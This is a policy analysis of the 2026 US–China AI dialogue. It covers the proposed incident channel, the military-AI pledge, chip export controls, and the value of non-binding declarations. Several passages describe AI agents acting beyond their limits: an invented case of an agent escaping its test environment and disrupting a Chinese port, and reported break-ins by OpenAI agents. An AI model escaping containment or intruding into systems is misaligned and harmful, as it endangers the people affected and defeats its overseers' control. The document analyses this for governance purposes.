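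The American and Chinese accounts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The State Council used "AI" in every matching phrase, as did Xinhua's announcement, *Urgent* (2026), and Guo at a briefing two days later.

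The name could matter if the two governments ever draft rules for the channel. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and no "SI incident" in that sense is known to have happened. American and Chinese officials presumably mean the same thing by the term, but a written definition would remove the doubt.

The dates differ too. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the September talks as the first.

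China's foreign ministry also announced that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents' friendship.

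### Whose idea of governance?

At the briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position and whether a two-country mechanism was enough to govern AI worldwide. The reporter said that China had long favoured broad international cooperation on AI, including ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping it under human control, while the United States preferred an arrangement limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. The reporter added that the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach.

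Guo did not answer either part directly, according to Sputnik. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel, but he also described the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway towards AI for good and for all", in the translation Beijing Review published as *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing evidently wants both a narrow arrangement with the United States and a wide one at the UN.

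The US government wants only a narrow arrangement. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue but rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US government had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

A commentary published on 1 October by China Economic Net, a state news site, gave some idea of what Beijing might bring to the dialogue. It suggested that the two countries work together on assessing risks, limiting how people use AI, preventing malicious use and responding to sudden dangers. It also criticized technology and trade barriers. American officials had kept chip controls out of the New York talks, but China can still raise them in the dialogue.

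### What an incident channel needs

Some people have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The people at each end need to know when to use it and what the other side will do when they call, which is harder to arrange than the line itself.

| Requirement | What it settles | Made public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Which kinds of event count, such as an escaped agent, a stolen model or an AI-assisted attack | None |
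| Threshold | How serious an event must be before a government sends an alert | "Serious incidents", and in the American proposal "national security events" |
| Staff | Which office sends and receives alerts, at any hour and in both languages | None |
| Duty to reply | How quickly the other side must answer, and with what | None |

Berkowitz noted the day after the agreement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In his November speech, Bessent added only the word "serious". The governments may have settled more in private, and they have some reason to keep part of it secret, since an attacker who knew the exact threshold could try to stay below it. But publishing a general definition and the name of the responsible office would reveal little, and without them nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the channel exists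 yet.

The definition determines whether the summer's incidents would count. OpenAI's models did not target a Chinese organisation when they broke into Hugging Face, and the Australian health database had no connection to China either. If an incident must directly threaten the other country, Washington would have had no reason to report these two. If the channel also covers events that reveal a new danger, such as agents coordinating without permission, both would probably count. A broader definition would be more useful for safety, but it would require each government to tell its rival about embarrassing failures at its own companies.

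A government also has to learn of an incident before it can tell another government. Even the FRONTIER bill would give American developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is far too long during an intrusion. An American official could therefore hear about an incident from the Chinese victim before the American company reports it.

### A hypothetical alert

In this invented case, an American developer is testing an unreleased agent that is good at finding flaws in software. On Monday evening the agent escapes its test environment and gets into the computers of a large Chinese port, where it copies files and disrupts the software that schedules the cranes. Engineers at the port see an intruder connecting from the United States.

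Chinese officials have no way of knowing that the incident is an accident. They might suspect preparation for a blockade and consider a counterattack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has warned about this kind of misunderstanding.

The developer notices on Tuesday morning, shuts down the agent and calls the government. Officials in Washington must then decide whether to send an alert. Under the September proposal's wording, they would ask whether this is a national security event, but the answer depends on whose security they consider. A few hours of delays at a foreign port hardly threaten the United States, but they could look very threatening to China. The threshold works only if the sender considers the harm to the receiver.

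If they decide to send the alert, a duty officer reports when the intrusion began, which internet addresses the agent used, and that the company did not intend the intrusion and has stopped the agent. The alert should also list the passwords the agent stole and any programs it left behind, so that the port can disable them. The hardest item is the software flaw the agent used to get in. The port needs to know about the flaw to repair it, but American ports may run the same software, and Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw before it is fixed there.

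In Beijing, another duty officer confirms receipt and passes the message to the port and to whoever is considering a response. If the agreement requires a reply, Washington hears back within, say, an hour. Without that requirement, silence could mean that Beijing is checking the facts, that it does not believe the message, or that nobody was on duty.

The alert cannot prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a government caught spying would have reason to claim the same. But the port's engineers can compare the alert with their own records. The explanation becomes more believable if the addresses and times match and the intruder's activity stopped when the Americans said they had shut the agent down. A second message a few days later could explain the cause and what the company has changed.

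In this story, the company noticed within a day, called at once and could stop every copy of the agent. A real incident might go less well. If criminals had used an open model that anyone can download, no company would have been monitoring it, and perhaps neither government would have known whom to warn, or about what. Officials could also lose time deciding which line to use, because an intrusion at a naval base might belong on the military channel that the two countries are setting up separately.

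### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the new dialogue so far, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the remarks. Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology.

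The exchange on testing, which had not appeared in the September texts, was the most substantial item. But it was an American expectation, and the two countries test for largely different things. Bessent warned against "illusions" about their differences. He was promoting cooperation on safety on behalf of Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

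Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm. In their opening remarks, Xi talked about managing differences, and Trump talked about trade, Iran and farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, like farm trade, rather than AI or chips.

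According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Nobody has publicly defined the term, which could refer to the incident channel, to the military pledge below or to something the two sides have yet to negotiate. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. BigGo's report deserves some caution because it also describes more progress on trade than Reuters found.

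Bessent gave two versions of the military pledge in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the broader version, humans "should always be involved" when an AI system makes a military decision of any kind. In the narrower one, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

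The two versions differ widely. Taken literally, the broader version would cover a ship's defences shooting down an incoming drone, which may have to happen faster than a person can decide. The narrower version would not cover such systems, and it would also allow an AI system to choose individual targets once a human had approved the operation. "Involved" is also undefined, as "human control" was in Lima.

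Both versions of the pledge go further than the Lima sentence, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima sentence in their readouts, while the details of the new pledge come from one American minister speaking on television. It is unclear whether Beijing would describe the pledge in either of the ways he did. Until both governments publish the same wording, it will be hard to hold either one to the pledge.

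### The November exchange and the G20 in Miami

There seems to be no public record of a separate meeting for the exchange due in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The presidents talked for an hour and also had to cover trade and Iran, so they would have had little time to compare methods of testing models. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

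If no other meeting took place, the governments missed the first deadline they set themselves, though that would be a small failure. By comparison, the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of their time. Reuters reported that they still have to complete tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027. Neither government appears to have announced an AI item for the meeting. The wider summit is unlikely to include one, because its American hosts have asked the G20 not to deal with AI.

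### Chips and export controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China. This had been an obvious gap, since Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips may be able to train models by renting computing power there.

Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". He had earlier disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the restrictions but now played down the disagreement. Smugglers may also be getting around the controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers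 containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had resigned as chief executive in November but returned on the 23rd, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

Beijing had proposed its own export controls a month earlier. The draft of 16 October lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain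 freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft is hard to reconcile with Xi's 2023 complaint about unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. But it brings Chinese practice closer to American practice, since Washington had used export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Both governments now claim the right to stop a model from leaving the country. Preventing misuse is a legitimate reason to do so, but the controls also protect a national lead, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose is behind a particular refusal.

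Bessent saw no conflict between the rivalry and the military pledge. He argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The events of the autumn partly support him. China accepted the incident channel although the Americans had refused to discuss chips, and Xi met Trump three days after the new restrictions. In 2024, the chip dispute had been enough to stall the talks. But the agreements of 2026 have not required either side to give anything up so far. A duty to disclose an accident at a leading laboratory, or to share a model's results on tests for dangerous capabilities, would be a harder test of whether the two governments can keep AI safety separate from their rivalry.

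### The Qiushi essay

In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

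The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and the party's journal can publish warnings about a danger while officials go on promoting the industry. It still matters for the talks because party officials look to the journal, Qiushi, for approved thinking. Americans who attended the Geneva talks thought the Chinese delegation regarded runaway AI as an academic worry. Two and a half years later, the essay in Qiushi describes it as a possible threat to human survival, while the American president calls such fears a conspiracy.

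## What non-binding declarations can do, and how they bear on the US–China talks

Nearly all international agreement on AI is "soft law", meaning texts that guide behaviour without creating legal duties. One exception is a treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and by March 2026 the EU and 18 countries had signed it, but according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) it was still not in force. For most governments, the realistic alternative to a declaration has been no agreement. Supporters and critics disagree about whether a declaration is much better than no agreement, and whether it helps the United States and China reach agreements of their own.

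### Shared terms and lasting bodies

Supporters say that declarations give governments a common vocabulary for risk. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on how open developers should be with users. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people.

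Some of those documents, including Chinese rules from 2021, are older than the Bletchley Declaration, so the summit cannot have produced all of this agreement. Governments at Bletchley probably recorded more common ground than they created. The declarations have not helped much with the terms that matter most now. When the US and China published their accounts of the September 2026 agreement, they used different names for the technology, and neither defined an "incident".

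There is better evidence that declarations create lasting bodies. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the General Assembly created both eleven months later. It also lists the network of AI safety institutes among what the AI summits added.

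Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, is less impressed. He describes "whiplash" between the launch of the AI safety institutes at Bletchley and the next two years, when Britain and the United States renamed theirs and the Paris summit felt like a trade show to many attendees. A new government can clearly change such a body's purpose. But the network of institutes, which began with the Seoul statement, survived a change of American president and was still producing guidance in 2026.

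### A standard for critics and a draft for lawmakers

Critics can also quote a public promise. Sixty British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Google had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but they had no power to enforce them.

Such pressure sometimes has more effect between states. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty and depends on transparency, peer pressure and shared norms, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The paper recommends it as an early model for controlling the computing power behind AI, but argues that a version for frontier AI would have to become much stronger.

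Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another about certain arms sales and export licences they have refused. Governments arranged no comparable reports at the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi summits, and they can hardly put pressure on a country over conduct they never hear about.

Supporters also see declarations as a basis for later law. Chesterman's precedent is human rights, where governments deliberately began with commitments that many countries would join but that required little of them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was non-binding, and the two main treaties based on it followed in 1966. California's SB 53 fits this pattern on a smaller scale and over a shorter period, since legislators built it on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

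The summit declarations fit this pattern less well. More countries endorsed them over time, but the commitments did not become stronger. The Bletchley declaration had 28 countries and warned of catastrophe, while the New Delhi declaration had 89 and did not mention risk. Many governments also stop at soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the 20 had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany can rely on EU law, but Japan, Kenya and South Africa have no law that covers general-purpose AI.

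The same survey found that soft law can have some force. Of the 181 recommendations it counted, 55 came from bodies with enforcement powers, so a company that ignores one of those may face consequences. No such body backs any of the summit declarations.

### Cheap signatures and missing laws

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 and China stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although neither text would have created a legal duty. Both governments evidently saw some disadvantage in signing, perhaps that it would set a precedent or give critics a sentence to quote. Their decisions are evidence against the common criticism that governments risk nothing by signing declarations.

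Signing a declaration is easy for governments with little to give up. Chesterman observes that in the long UN talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to use such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The Call for Control of September 2026 seems to fit this pattern, since few of the countries behind it have a leading AI developer.

Critics also argue that promises take the place of binding rules. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald about the 2025 Paris summit compared AI with cars, noting that thousands of people died before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s. Voluntary commitments do not always prevent binding rules, since legislators in the EU and California passed them anyway. The White House commitments of July 2023 support the criticism better. They were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years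 later Congress has not passed any.

The commitments may not be the main reason legislation was delayed, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists appear to have dissuaded Congress from regulating by arguing that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. If so, rivalry with China delayed a law more than the commitments did, and a US–China agreement might do more to make a law possible than another declaration would.

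The best-supported complaint about non-binding texts is that they let companies write their own tests. Chesterman argues that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, and that governments have been slow to confront this. In the Global Digital Compact, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. The four leading developers that weakened their promises to pause could do so because they had written the detailed rules themselves.

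The Paris Call drew the same complaint in November 2026. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, still supported it. A binding law would not by itself satisfy the critics, because California's law also lets each company choose its own thresholds.

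### Which texts the two countries have joined

The table lists the main texts since 2023, with the American and Chinese participants in each. An "outside test" is one done by someone other than the model's developer. One less familiar entry is a statement from APEC, a forum of 21 Asian and Pacific economies including the United States and China. Issued in Chengdu in July 2026, it encourages "safety-first" AI development, market-led policies, and open-source models with strong safeguards. The text is in Guangming Online's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026).

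| Text | American participants | Chinese participants | Calls for outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | Government and companies | None | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None | Government | Tester not named |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Government | None | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Government | Government | No |
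| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Government and companies | None | Yes |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Government | Government | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from May 2024 | 11 companies | 3 companies | Optional |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Government | None | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Government | None | Yes |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Government | Government | No |
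| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Government | Government | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Government | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Government | Government | No |
| APEC forum statement, July 2026 | Government | Government | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | None | Yes |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Government | Government | No |
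| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | President and 6 companies | None | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Companies | None | Yes |

The US and Chinese governments have both joined seven of these texts, none of which calls for outside testing. China has not joined any text that does, partly because nobody asked it to join some of them, such as the G7 code and the White House commitments. Beijing requires testing at home, so it does not object to testing itself, but it may object to foreign testers or to rules drafted by its rivals.

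Whether the United States joins a text depends more on who is president. Under Biden, it joined every government text in the table except China's initiative. Under Trump, it has stayed out of the Paris statement, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. It has joined New Delhi's much softer declaration and made separate arrangements with Beijing and with American companies.

Companies do not always follow their governments. Zhipu made the Seoul commitments although the Chinese government adopted no text there, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. A government can also take part in discussions without signing. Stanciuc reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in those on the Paris Call.

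### Wide agreement first, or Washington and Beijing first?

Broad declarations could prepare the way for two-country deals, because rivals may accept in a large group what neither wants to concede to the other alone. The timing in 2023 fits this idea, since Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks two weeks after their governments accepted the Bletchley Declaration. The timing in 2026 does not, because Bessent proposed the incident channel to China on 20 September, the day before Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, which asked for shared incident reports. The break-ins that summer probably prompted both the proposal and the Call.

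Points that the United States and China agree on do not automatically appear in wider declarations either. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, they issued a joint declaration with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. People's Daily's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. The three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI, even to repeat the Lima sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

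APEC members were meeting in the same city that week. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chairs their senior officials' meeting, said they had reached a consensus on AI that focused on safe deployment and responsible use (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). An agreement that general does little to help officials decide when one country must warn another.

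Others argue that a deal between the United States and China has to come first. The two countries hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a limit on frontier AI that excludes either would achieve little. Developers also cite the rivalry as their reason for hurrying. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

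*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this view to its conclusion with a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each independently check whether everyone was complying, with help from satellites and intercepted signals. The draft borrows wording from the Cold War treaty on missile defence, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification.

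A serious scare might make such a deal possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites US–Soviet cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Chesterman similarly notes that governments created the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars. Without a crisis, the United States and China, which have the most influence over frontier AI, also have the most to lose by accepting limits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

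A two-country deal could also leave everyone else out and weaken the United Nations. After the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China has many partners among developing countries at the UN, so this position suits its interests as well as its principles. China has still talked to the United States separately and founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

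Many countries have reason to worry about exclusion. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for a UN advisory body in 2024, recalls that the body counted the members of seven leading AI initiatives that year. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and about a hundred states belonged to none. A warning line between Washington and Beijing, for example, would not have alerted Australia when the OpenAI agent got into one of its government websites in June 2026.

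The history of nuclear arms control suggests that an agreement begun by two countries can later include others. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost every country has since joined it. But the two powers wrote it to suit themselves, requiring other members to give up nuclear weapons while the countries that already had them promised only to negotiate about disarmament. If Washington and Beijing settled the first rules on frontier AI between themselves, countries that rent their computing power or models from abroad could expect similar treatment.

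The order of bilateral and wider talks matters less for an incident channel. The US and China can exchange telephone numbers without waiting for the UN, while a wider group works on defining an incident. A binding limit on development would be different because it would need both countries from the start and would affect every country that uses their models.

### What rivals can safely share

American and Soviet officials worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests while their governments were still building weapons against each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI safety work that rivals could share in a similar way. They considered four dangers: joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology,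 or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these tests to four fields and judged the first two in the table to be easier than the others.

| Field | Example | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Check only claims agreed in advance |
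| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favour its own firms | Leave out sensitive national security details |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | Share general testing software instead |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Methods that also improve a rival's models | Begin with less sensitive abilities |

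Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking a claim that somebody has already made. If a Chinese laboratory states that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that statement. The verifier need not learn how the model works, so the check should not help anyone build a better one. The Open Skies Treaty followed the same principle. Its members could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on beforehand. Members can also withdraw from such arrangements, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

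For AI, many of the best verification tools do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that physical inspections of data centres can often be used instead. That would require a lot of trust, because inspectors could learn about a data centre's equipment and defences. The method governments could use soonest is therefore one of the most intrusive, which is a good reason to fund research on the alternatives now. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, so that neither side can easily hide a backdoor.

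Two countries can draft a protocol, or written procedure, using only what both already know, so neither has to reveal anything new. Incident reporting is a good candidate. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent has said that future talks could also cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither government wants either outcome, regardless of which country is ahead in AI.

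Evaluation methods, which Bessent also wants to discuss, are harder to share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to think step by step improves its results on many tasks, and developers have built this instruction into some of their products. Someone who wants to develop a dangerous ability can also use a demanding test of it as a target.

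Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in sharing tests for biased or false content, research on making tests reliable, and ways to test the systems that monitor and control a model. The last looks like the best place to start, because better monitoring could help stop an agent that has escaped and should not make the agent more capable. Tests for bias are safe to share, but they have little to do with catastrophe.

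### Leaked secrets and lost time

Even careful cooperation on safety may help a rival improve its technology. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology itself. When a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the model usually becomes both safer and more useful, so a government that shared an improved version of this method would also help its rival's industry.

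Refusing to hold official talks would not keep ordinary safety research secret, because American and Chinese scientists are already in close contact. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures end in 2022 and cover only published research, so they do not show how much the leading companies could safely reveal.

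The side that is behind might also use talks to gain time, and Washington and Beijing already distrusted each other's motives in 2024. This suspicion is most reasonable about an agreement to slow down, because a country that cheated would gain the time the other lost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that even after a major crisis, states might cooperate only if they could check each other's compliance.

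An incident warning does not raise this problem, since neither country has to stop work to send one. China also gained no relief from chip controls in the 2026 talks.

Where verification is too difficult, arms control scholars tend to recommend norms, openness, confidence-building measures and contact between experts, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. An official who receives a call about a runaway agent will have only minutes to decide whether to believe it was an accident, and that is easier if the official has spoken with the caller before.
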